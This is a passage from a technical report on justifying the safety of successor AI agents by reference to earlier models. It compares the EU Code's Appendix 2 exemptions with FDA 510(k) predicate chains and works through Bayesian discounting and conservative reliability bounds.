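As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have relied on Appendix 2. Some may have done so without the public knowing, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the developer of a qualifying model doesn't have to publish a summary. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still partly define safety and compliance by their own criteria, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions as decisions. Appendix 2 is a partial exception, since a developer has to defend its choice of reference model to the Office, though not to the public.

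The Office's known guidance from 2026 concerns other parts of the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July the Office discussed how developers could learn from the way people use released models. The Office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer might proceed because competitors may already have released something unsafe. It wants developers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the rules on who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

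The Office may soon learn whether anyone uses the exemptions. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Appendix 2 offers exemptions in both areas.

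### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

In the US, a company with a new moderate-risk medical device can usually show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, instead of proving its safety from scratch. The company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology is also the same, the new device qualifies. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the change doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most applications include no clinical trial.

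Devices sold before 28 May 1976, when the law took effect, can serve as predicates, much like the EU's pre-Code models. So can devices the FDA later cleared by comparison with them, and devices cleared by comparison with those. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the process is about equivalence rather than safety. If the first device in a line was never shown to be safe, equivalence to it is little evidence that a later device is safe.

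By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, and over 95% of them were 510(k) clearances. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. The researchers saw this as a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

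| | EU Code, Appendix 2 | US 510(k) route |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, which must justify the decision to the AI Office | The FDA, before the device goes on sale |
| What the comparison saves | Mainly outside evaluation and some reporting | Usually the clinical trials that full approval would require |
| Permitted changes | Minor increases in capability, if the risk doesn't materially rise | New technology, if it raises no different safety questions and the data show equal safety |
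| Old products accepted | Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 | Devices sold before 28 May 1976 |
| Can a product that qualified by comparison become a reference? | Apparently not | Yes |

### How chains of comparison drift

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such line of devices, which led to the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its maker, DePuy, recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. In a British registry, around 13% of patients with the XL version needed another operation within five years.

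The FDA had cleared the ASR XL hip implant without a clinical trial. Ardaugh and her co-authors traced its predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. These included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. A device with a poor record can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has forced it off the market. They chose this implant because it had failed, so their study can't be used to estimate how often a long chain of predicates leads to harm. But it does show that a device can be dangerous even when every comparison in the chain satisfied the rules.

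Even a much stricter margin than the 20% discussed earlier lets risk compound across versions. If each version may be 5% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times as risky as the original. If the original agent caused 0.7 severe events per 100,000 tasks, within N's limit of one, the eighth successor could exceed that limit even though every version had passed its comparison.

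Nobody would notice any of these steps in the data. An assessor would need more than 3,000 severe events from each version to distinguish a 5% increase from chance. At 0.7 events per 100,000 tasks, that means over 400 million tasks per version.

The 63% is a worst case, in which the risk rises by the full allowance at every step. If each version were equally likely to be 5% better or 5% worse, the total change after ten steps would typically be around 17% in either direction. But developers have commercial reasons to keep adding capability and access, so the steps are more likely to go in the same direction.

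The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with the original. A 5% allowance then stays at 5%, however many versions there are. The comparison becomes harder as the original ages, because later versions do work that it never did, but the developer then has to admit that the old assessment no longer fits. Congress adopted this remedy for one kind of update in 2022. A company can agree a plan with the FDA for future changes to a device, such as retraining its AI, then make those changes without a new application. When a company later needs a predicate, it can use only the version from before those changes.

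The EU's Code seems to block chains in a similar way. A reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment unless it predates the Code. When a reference loses its status, any model that relied on it must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This wording implies that a model excused from those parts hasn't completed the full assessment, and so can't become a reference. If N qualified by comparison with P, N's successor would have to be compared with P or another eligible reference, or go through the full assessment. A full assessment also measures the model's risk against the developer's criteria for acceptable risk, not against its predecessor, so earlier drift doesn't carry over unless the developer relaxes the criteria.

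However, the Code doesn't explicitly state this prohibition, so a developer could argue that N did complete the full assessment, because the assessment's rules allowed the exemptions. The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

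## Discounting the record of earlier systems

Under the EU's test and the FDA's route, the new product either may rely on the old one or may not. Statisticians have methods for the cases in between, where P's record is evidence about N but weaker than N's own tests. Most of these methods come from drug trials, where a company may want to add the results of earlier trials to a new one that is too small on its own.

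### The power prior

The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible failure rate, to a power between 0 and 1:

π(p | D₀, a) ∝ L(p | D₀)ᵃ × π₀(p)

Here p is N's unknown rate of severe events per task, D₀ is P's record, and L(p | D₀) is the probability of that record if the rate were p. π₀(p) is the assessor's belief about p before seeing any record, π(p | D₀, a) is the belief after taking P's record into account, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent a is the discount weight. At a = 0 the assessor ignores P, and at a = 1 each of P's tasks counts as much as one of N's. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains that weights above 1 generally make no sense, because old data would count for more than new data.

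For a clean record the formula becomes very simple. The probability of m clean tasks is (1 − p)ᵐ, and raising it to the power a gives (1 − p)ᵃᵐ, which is the probability of a × m clean tasks. If the assessor starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and N then completes n clean tests, the 95% upper bound is

p ≈ 3/(a × m + n)

With a 30% detection rate, P's 10 million tasks count as 3 million. At a discount weight of 0.01, the 3 million count as 30,000. Adding N's 3,000 clean tests gives 33,000 tasks and a bound of 1 in 11,000, about nine times higher than the claim allows.

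### The tipping point

Nobody can prove that 0.01 is the right weight, but the assessor can check which weights would be enough to support the claim. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) describes how to do this by varying one assumption over a planned series of values and reporting the first value at which the conclusion changes.

| Discount weight | Tasks that count | 95% upper bound on N's rate |
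|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 33,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.05 | 153,000 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.099 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,503,000 | 1 in 501,000 |
| 1 | 3,003,000 | 1 in 1,001,000 |

The claim holds only if the weight is at least about 0.10. The developer and the reviewer can therefore argue about whether ten of P's tasks provide at least as much evidence about N as one of N's own, instead of whether N is "similar" to P.

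Such analyses have become common when companies submit borrowed data to drug regulators, according to *NP-LEAP* (2026). In its example, a difference in 12-month survival was convincing only if at least 90% of the historical data were treated as comparable. The FDA accepted a less demanding case for belimumab, a lupus drug. FDA staff knew the trial in children, with 93 patients, was too small to settle the matter alone, so they also relied on an analysis that borrowed from adult studies. The benefit was convincing if the adult studies had a prior weight of at least 55%. That weight is the probability that the adult results apply, so it can't be compared with the 0.10 for N.

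A few more tests of N would hardly change the tipping point. It would still be 0.09 after 30,000 clean tests, and halving it to 0.05 would take 150,000. A lower detection rate would change it much more. If the rate were 14%, the lower bound from the staged events, P's record would count as 1.4 million tasks and the tipping point would rise to 0.21.

At a weight of 0.10, about 99% of the tasks behind the claim are P's, so the claim would hold even if nobody had tested N. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) warns about this problem in trials with children. If companies didn't discount the adult results, those results alone would often meet the criteria for success, regardless of the results in children. The draft suggests converting borrowed evidence into an equivalent number of new patients and comparing that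 with the size of the new trial. For N, that means comparing 297,000 borrowed tasks with 3,000 of its own.

If N's rate p is k times P's, then P's rate is p/k, and m clean tasks from P are about as probable as m/k clean tasks from N. For a clean record, a weight of 0.10 therefore gives the same bound as assuming that N is ten times as dangerous as P. The developer can defend that weight by arguing that N is at most ten times as dangerous.

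This allowance is large but not absurd, since the violation rate that Li and colleagues measured rose by a factor of 3.4 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Those violations were a common kind of failure, and nobody knows whether rates of rare, severe events vary more or less between versions.

The equivalence holds only if the old record contains no events. Suppose P had caused 30 severe events in 3 million tasks, or one per 100,000. At a weight of 0.10, these become three events in 300,000 tasks, which is still one per 100,000. The power prior makes the assessor less certain of P's rate but doesn't shift the estimate, so an assessor who expects N to be systematically worse needs to add a separate correction. The FDA draft allows such a correction if there is reliable evidence of the bias's size.

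### Estimating how much systems differ

If several earlier systems are available, the assessor can use the differences between them to decide how much their records should count. A hierarchical model treats each system's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here θⱼ is the natural logarithm of system j's failure rate, μ is the average of these logarithms across systems, and τ is their standard deviation. If τ is 0, all systems have the same failure rate and the assessor can pool their records in full. If τ is very large, the old systems provide almost no information about the new one. At τ = 0.7, a system one standard deviation above μ fails about twice as often as a system at μ.

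The model assumes that N is exchangeable with its predecessors. This assumption fails if N can do something none of them could, or if rates have been rising from version to version.

Suppose there are J predecessors, and s² is the variance of the random error in each one's measured log rate. That is roughly one divided by the number of failures observed. If τ is known, the variance of a prediction for N is

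τ² + (τ² + s²)/J

More data on each predecessor reduces s² but not τ². With ten predecessors, ten recorded failures each, and τ = 0.7, the 95% range for N's rate runs from the central estimate divided by 4.3 to the central estimate multiplied by 4.3. A hundred times as much data on every predecessor would reduce that factor only to 4.2. Unlimited data on unlimited predecessors would still leave it at 3.9, because N can differ from the average as much as any other system does.

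Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that the spread in a hierarchical model can be translated into a discount weight, a link that *ANPP* (2024) extends to power priors whose weight is itself uncertain. For a single predecessor with E recorded failures, the weight is approximately

a = 1/(1 + 2τ²E)

| Failures in the old record | Weight if τ = 0.1 | Worth in N's own failures | Weight if τ = 0.7 | Worth in N's own failures |
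|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 0.093 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 33 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 48 | 0.001 | 1.02 |

The weight given to P's record has to fall as that record grows. If systems' failure rates typically differ by a factor of two, even a record with 1,000 failures provides only about as much information about N as seeing N fail once. An assessor who keeps the weight at 0.10 while P completes another 100 million tasks greatly overstates what P's record shows about N.

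P has no severe events, so this table doesn't apply to it directly. The developer could estimate τ from milder failures and argue that severe ones vary to a similar degree. Under the model, N's rate has at least a 95% chance of being less than ten times P's if τ is below about 1. A τ of 1 means that rates typically differ between systems by a factor of 2.7.

Estimating τ precisely requires many systems, no matter how many tasks each has completed. If three predecessors give an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 4.4, even if each one's rate is known exactly. This means systems might typically differ by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 80. With ten predecessors, the interval narrows to 0.48 to 1.3, or a factor between 1.6 and 3.6.

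With only one predecessor there are no differences to measure, so the assessor has to assume a spread. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data*, which compares ways of using a single historical study, calls for particular care here and tries three settings. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, use a half-normal distribution with a scale of 1 for the spread, τ, which they describe as common. That scale gives a 32% chance that τ is above 1, while a scale of 0.5, which other trial statisticians have used, gives a 5% chance. If P is the only predecessor, the choice between these two conventions could decide whether N's claim passes.

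### Credibility in insurance

Insurers have a similar problem when they set the premium for a customer with a short claims history. They combine the customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate, with Z = n/(n + k)

Z is the credibility of the customer's own record, n is the amount of that record, and k is the amount at which the record and the class average count equally. In the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann's version, k is the random variation within one customer's record divided by the variation between customers. Insurers use credibility widely in health, group life and property insurance, and *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus* notes that some laws require it.

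Suppose coding agents average one severe event per 100,000 tasks, and the standard deviation between agents is also one per 100,000. For event counts, k is the average rate divided by the variance between agents, or 100,000 tasks here. N's 3,000 tests then have a credibility of 3,000/103,000, or 3%. Its clean results lower the estimate only from 1 to 0.97 severe events per 100,000 tasks. If the agents were more alike, k would be larger and N's own tests would get even less weight.

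At 0.97 per 100,000, N seems to meet its claim, but this is only a best estimate. If rates among agents follow an exponential distribution, which fits these figures, the 95% upper bound for N is 3/103,000, or 2.9 per 100,000. An insurer can use best estimates because its errors average out over thousands of customers, but a developer making a claim about one agent needs the upper bound.

Credibility also depends on N belonging to the class. If N has access that the other agents lack, the class average is the wrong starting point, yet it carries 97% of the weight in the estimate.

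### Robust mixture priors

A fixed discount weight stays the same regardless of N's test results, so P's record can almost hide an alarming result. Suppose N destroys a customer database in one of its 3,000 tests. The tests alone would put the upper bound at 1 in 630. With P's record added at a weight of 0.10, the bound is 1 in 64,000, compared with 1 in 101,000 if N had no failures.

The FDA draft calls this static discounting and contrasts it with dynamic discounting, in which the new data help determine how much the old data count. One dynamic method gives the power prior's weight a probability distribution and updates it with the new results. But Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that the weight doesn't settle at 1 even if old and new data agree perfectly. Another proof, summarised in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the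 Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), shows that in a broad class of models the weight eventually falls to zero if there is any discrepancy, however small.

Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a different dynamic method in 2014, the robust mixture prior:

π(p) = w × π_S(p) + (1 − w) × π_V(p)

π_S is the distribution of N's rate if P's record applies in full, and π_V is a vague distribution for use if it doesn't apply. The starting weight w is the probability that P is a valid guide, so 1 − w is the similarity doubt, the probability that it isn't. Schmidli and colleagues built π_S from a hierarchical model of several earlier trials, but here P's record alone will do. Bayes' rule then updates w:

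w*/(1 − w*) = w/(1 − w) × f(y | S)/f(y | V)

Here y is N's test results, f(y | S) and f(y | V) are the probabilities of those results under the two distributions, and w* is the updated weight.

Suppose the vague distribution treats every rate from zero to 1 in 1,000 as equally likely. N's clean tests then support the claim with 95% probability only if the assessor starts with a weight of at least 85% on P's record. If N instead has one severe event in its 3,000 tests, a starting weight of 85% falls to 2%, because the chance of that result is only about one in 1,000 if P's record applies. The upper bound rises to about 1 in 1,100, close to what N's tests could support alone.

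This protection depends heavily on the choice of vague distribution. Trial statisticians often choose one that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is reasonable for the share of patients who respond to a drug. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same distribution to estimate a component's failure rate, and notes that it is generally conservative because its average is 50%. In a mixture, it has the opposite effect. The vague distribution predicts that N will fail about half the time, so 3,000 tests without a failure count overwhelmingly in favour of P's record.

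| Alternative if P's record doesn't apply | Starting weight needed to support the claim |
|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0.6% |
| Any rate from 0 to 1 in 1,000 is equally likely | 85% |
| N's own tests only, with the weight capped at its starting value | 95% |

With the first alternative, an assessor who started out more than 99% sure that P was irrelevant would still end up accepting the claim. Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), statisticians at the FDA, point out in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* that, in general, the starting weight doesn't limit how much the analysis finally borrows. Their method, in the last row, scales the update so that the weight can fall but never rise. Clean tests then leave the weight where it started, and to accept the claim the assessor has to be about 95% sure that P's record applies before the tests begin.

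### When old and new data conflict

Dynamic discounting helps only if the new tests can reveal a conflict. An agent whose failure rate is ten times N's limit would still have about a three in four chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and after such a pass the mixture prior would give P's record more weight.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that no method of discounting can avoid this trade-off in a large class of standard tests. P's record is fixed before N is tested, so any rule for combining the two reduces to a rule about N's results alone, such as "accept the claim if all 3,000 tests are clean". If N's true rate is exactly at the limit, that rule accepts the claim 97% of the time. Reducing that figure to 5% takes the same 300,000 clean tests that would be needed without P's record.

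They illustrate this with a planned trial of a cancer drug in 40 children, after 12 of 40 adults responded to it. Without the adult data, at least 13 children must respond before the researchers conclude that the drug beats a 20% response rate. A worthless drug would achieve this 4.3% of the time. When the adult data are included through a fixed power prior, a mixture or a hierarchical model, 12 responses are enough, but the chance of a false success rises to 8.8%. An adaptive power prior requires 11 responses, and the chance of a false success rises to 16%. Tightening each method's threshold to restore the original error rate brings the requirement back to 13.

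Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still consider borrowing extremely useful. If the old data are a good guide, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely. In their view, a developer who borrows has to give up strict control of false positives and defend the relevance of the old data instead.

The errors are larger if someone chooses the old data after seeing the results. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) simulated a drug trial with 60 patients that could borrow untreated control groups from eight earlier trials of 30 patients each. The simulation used a robust mixture prior with a starting weight of 90% on the historical data, and the intended false positive rate was 2.5%.

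| Earlier trials used | False positives, no time trend | False positives, with time trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| All but the one with the highest response rate | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| The subset most likely to produce a positive result | 6.2% | 7.3% |

In the runs with a time trend, response rates without the drug rose from about 14% in the oldest trial to 20% in the new one, so the old control groups made a useless drug look effective. A developer whose newer agents attempt riskier work than its older ones would be borrowing from a record with the same kind of trend.

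Dropping an awkward trial also made the remaining ones look more alike, so the model borrowed more from them. The method can't correct for this, because the missing trial isn't in its data. The distortion was smaller when the new trial had 500 patients, with the most favourable subset producing 4.4% false positives. A developer that leaves its worst earlier agent out of a hierarchical model would benefit from both a lower average rate and a smaller estimated spread.

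Chiam and colleagues also reanalysed a real trial of the arthritis drug secukinumab, in which 24 patients took the drug and six took a placebo. Without borrowed data, the probability that the drug worked was 95.9%, just short of the required 97.5%. Adding placebo patients from all eight earlier trials raised it to 99.4%. Borrowing only from the most favourable trial increased the estimated benefit from 34 to 44 percentage points.

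The FDA draft asks companies to choose their sources and methods before the new trial, to simulate plausible degrees of conflict between the earlier and new data, and to report results for different amounts of borrowing. The draft isn't binding and concerns drugs, but N's developer could follow most of it unchanged. The developer could simulate three versions of N, one as safe as P, one at the limit, and one ten times over it, and report how often each would pass.

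Statisticians disagree about whether to use the false positive rate to decide how much to borrow. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) links the amount of borrowing directly to the increase in false positives, so a company can first decide how many extra false positives it will tolerate. The FDA draft recommends against using this rate to measure borrowing. It argues that anyone who borrows already believes the old data are relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the method by assuming that the drug has no effect. That is a fair point about measuring influence, but the reviewer of a safety case still needs to know how often a dangerous agent would pass.

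### Discounting in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have only begun to use these methods. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian way to score language models in which an evaluator can include results from earlier tests as prior evidence when justified. The evaluator still has to decide how much those results should count.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evidence about an earlier model doesn't apply to a new one by default, even if new models appear too quickly for anyone to test each one fully. Claims about a model's outputs need new evidence whenever the model changes materially, although evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. By contrast, the familiar argument that an updated model is safe because its predecessors were used safely effectively gives the old record a weight of 1.

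This suggests using several weights for N instead of one. The developer might defend a weight of 0.10 or more for the short programming jobs that P also did, but the weight should be zero for the cloud jobs, which P never did.

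## Bounds that hold when the prior is disputed

The verdict on N in the discounting calculations depended on numbers that nobody could prove, such as the spread between agents or the starting weight on P's record. When a developer and a reviewer can't agree on such a number, they can still use conservative Bayesian inference to work out what follows from the beliefs they share. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as being 90% sure that a failure rate is below some limit. Many priors (complete assignments of probabilities to the possible failure rates) will fit those beliefs. The assessor updates each of them on the test results using Bayes' rule and reports the worst resulting conclusion.

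### The worst case that fits the stated beliefs

The method formalises a habit of reasoning among nuclear engineers. In the early 1990s, experts assessing the Sizewell B reactor in Britain could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that someone fairly confident of the stronger figure can treat the weaker one as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined when this is justified in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

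In their simplest case, the assessor states one belief, that the probability of failure per demand is at most y, and holds it with confidence 1 − x. The worst prior that fits puts all of the confidence at y itself and all of the doubt on a system that fails every time. The expected probability of failure is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

An assessor who believes in a bound of one in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% sure of it to support a claim of one in 1,000, and few experts could defend that much confidence.

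Testing helps quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. After n clean tests, the remaining 1% of doubt does the most damage at some failure probability z that is bad but still has a fair chance of passing them all. The expected probability of failure becomes

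[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

For 50 clean tests, the worst-case value of z is about 0.0202, or one failure in 50 demands. A system with that failure rate passes all 50 tests 36% of the time, while a system at 0.0005 passes them 97.5% of the time. Passing all 50 therefore reduces the doubt from 1% to 0.37%. The worst-case expected probability of failure is then 0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.0202 = 0.000573, down from 0.0105 before the tests.

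After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.000504, and it can never fall below 0.0005, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower values. An assessor who thinks the software may contain no faults can get a figure below 0.0005. If 90 of the 99 percentage points of confidence are assigned to the software having no faults, the same 1,000 tests reduce the bound to 0.000032. Such a belief might be justified for a simple shutdown program, but not for an agent that runs on a language model.

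The assessor can also ask for confidence in a limit instead of an expected rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) did this for driverless cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that a car causes at most one fatal event per 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95% sure that it causes at most one per 100 million, roughly the human rate. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at one in 10 billion and the other 10% just above one in 100 million. The odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to provide a likelihood ratio of 2.11:

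e^(n × (10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰)) = 2.11, so n ≈ 75.5 million miles

Without any prior belief, the 3/n rule would require 300 million. Similarly, if an assessor were 90% sure that N causes at most one severe event per 10 million tasks, N would need 75,500 clean tasks instead of 300,000. The 3,000 it has completed raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.3%.

### Replacing a system with one believed to be better

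P is the obvious source for a belief about N. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what such a belief is worth in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Their model has an old system A and a new system B, with unknown failure probabilities p_A and p_B. The assessor states a confidence c that B is no worse, and a doubt α about whether A meets some figure q:

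P(p_B ≤ p_A) = c and P(p_A ≤ q) = 1 − α

In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so the assessor can only be sure that

P(p_B ≤ q) ≥ c − α

If B could fail every time when this doesn't hold, its expected probability of failure could be as high as 1 − (c − α)(1 − q). With c at 90%, α at 1% and q at 0.001, that upper bound is 11%. Ten tests of B without a failure reduce the bound to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. The bound can't fall below q, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, because B could still be exactly as bad.

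An assessor who knows more about A can do better. In another example, the assessor has a full distribution for A's failure probability, with an average of ten failures per 10,000 demands.

| Clean tests of B | Worst expected failures per 10,000 demands, c = 90% | Same, c = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 1.05 | 0.10 |

Each floor is set so that A's failure probability has a 1 − c chance of being below it. If confidence in the improvement is 90%, then in the worst case B gets no credit for the 10% of possibilities in which A is least likely to fail.

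Littlewood and colleagues proved that using A's distribution as the prior for B becomes optimistic once B starts passing tests, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. This prior seems cautious because it gives B no credit for being better. But B might be merely poor in cases where A would be terrible, and a poor system can pass tests for longer before it fails. In one example, the worst expected rate after 100,000 tests without a failure is 26 failures per million demands, while using A's distribution as the prior gives about 9.

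To apply the theorem to N, the assessor needs a bound on P's rate of severe events. At a 30% detection rate, P's record counts as 3 million clean tasks. An assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely is then 99.75% sure that P causes at most two severe events per million tasks. The confidence that N also meets this bound is at least c − 0.25%. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on rates just above N's limit of one severe event per 100,000 tasks, and N's own clean tasks have to raise the confidence to 95%.

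| Confidence that N is no worse than P | Clean tasks N needs |
|---|---|
| 99% | None |
| 95% | 6,400 |
| 90% | 97,000 |
| 80% | 197,000 |
| 60% | 319,000 |

At 60%, P's record saves nothing, since the 3/n rule requires only 300,000 tasks and no belief about P.

The developer therefore needs good grounds for its value of c, and those are scarce. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case of anyone putting a number on this belief. In the comparison of nine product families described earlier, the newer model broke rules more often than its predecessor in four, which would suggest a c of only about 56%. Most of those differences were small, so the developer may do better with a weaker claim that it can be more confident in. If it were 95% sure that N is at most three times as risky as P, N would need about 13,000 clean tasks.

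Confidence in an improvement also depends on how the new system was produced. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several cases. If engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent monitor that can step in, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed, unless the monitor causes failures of its own. The improvement then holds whatever the old system's true failure rate. A new product from a better development process offers less assurance, because it could be an unusually poor result of a good process. P with a second command filter would be like the first case, while N, with its new training and tools, is more like the second.

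### When a longer record stops helping

In the table for N, the assessor settled on c after seeing P's record. Salako and colleagues also studied an assessor who states it beforehand and lets the old record change it. This assessor has confidence φ that B is no worse than A, and confidence θ, for each system separately, that it meets a strict engineering goal ε. If φ is greater than θ and θ is above 50%, the lowest confidence that B's rate is within a limit p is

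(φ + θ − 1)L(ε, ε) / [(φ + θ − 1)L(ε, ε) + (1 − φ)L(p₀, p) + (φ − θ)L(p, p)]

Here L(a, b) = (1 − a)^n_A × (1 − b)^n_B is the probability that both records are clean if A's rate is a and B's is b, and p₀ is the lowest rate that anyone considers possible. The formula covers three possible cases: both systems meet the goal, both are just over the limit, or A is almost perfect while B is just over the limit.

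One example is a driverless car that moves to a new city after driving without a fatal event in an old one. With θ at 90%, the goal at one fatal event per 10 billion miles, and p₀ at 10⁻¹⁵, the formula gives the number of miles the car must drive in the new city without a fatal event to support 95% confidence that the rate there is at most one per 100 million miles.

| Clean miles in the old city | New miles needed, φ = 95% | New miles needed, φ = 99% |
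|---|---|---|
| None | 81 million | 77 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million | 12 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | None |
| 7.55 billion | 88 million | None |
| 100 billion | 1.02 billion | 850 million |

The old record helps at first because it makes it less likely that the car is just over the limit in both cities. But a car that only just met the goal would have caused about ten fatal events in 100 billion miles, so a clean record of that length makes such a car less likely too. The assessor has stated nothing that rules out the remaining possibility, which is that the car was almost perfect in the old city and is just over the limit in the new one.

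Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support such a belief, and they agree. They recommend looking for the evidence that makes the belief absurd and adding a further belief based on it. For N, that evidence might be a finding from earlier releases that very safe agents did not tend to have unsafe successors. They also warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable result.

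### Correlated tests and records with failures

Each of these calculations treats the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped that assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknowns, the chance x that a test fails and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test in a run has the same outcome, so the chance of a run without failures is 1 − x however long the run is.

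They then considered an assessor who sees a 5% chance that results cluster in this way. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A long enough run of independent successes is improbable at any fixed failure rate above zero, but if the tests were all too easy, a long run of successes is as probable as a short one. The same is true if the program marking the tests can't recognise a failure.

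In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. A doubt of 0.35% about positive correlation raises the bound to one in ten. A few failures among the successes can help, because they show that the outcomes are not all bound to be the same. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure also requires much more testing.

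More clean runs in the same mock companies therefore won't resolve doubts about the companies themselves. N's developer would do better to vary the companies and to plant failures to see whether the marking program catches them.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to records that contain failures. They found a general solution for the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure, given any number of past successes and failures. Earlier work had mostly solved special cases.

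They also measured how much more testing this caution requires. If an assessor starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for about 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who states only how much of that prior lies in each of three ranges needs 46,861, about ten times as many. With one failure on record, the two assessors need 9,229 and 52,320. As the assessor divides the prior into more and narrower ranges, the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

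Their paper also shows that a result holds only for the quantity it was calculated for. The prior that is worst for the next 46 demands may not be worst for an upper bound on the failure rate, so the developer should choose the form of the claim before doing the calculation.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a worst-case calculation assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a risk report gives only the probability of a disaster if its own argument is correct. With X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

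P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

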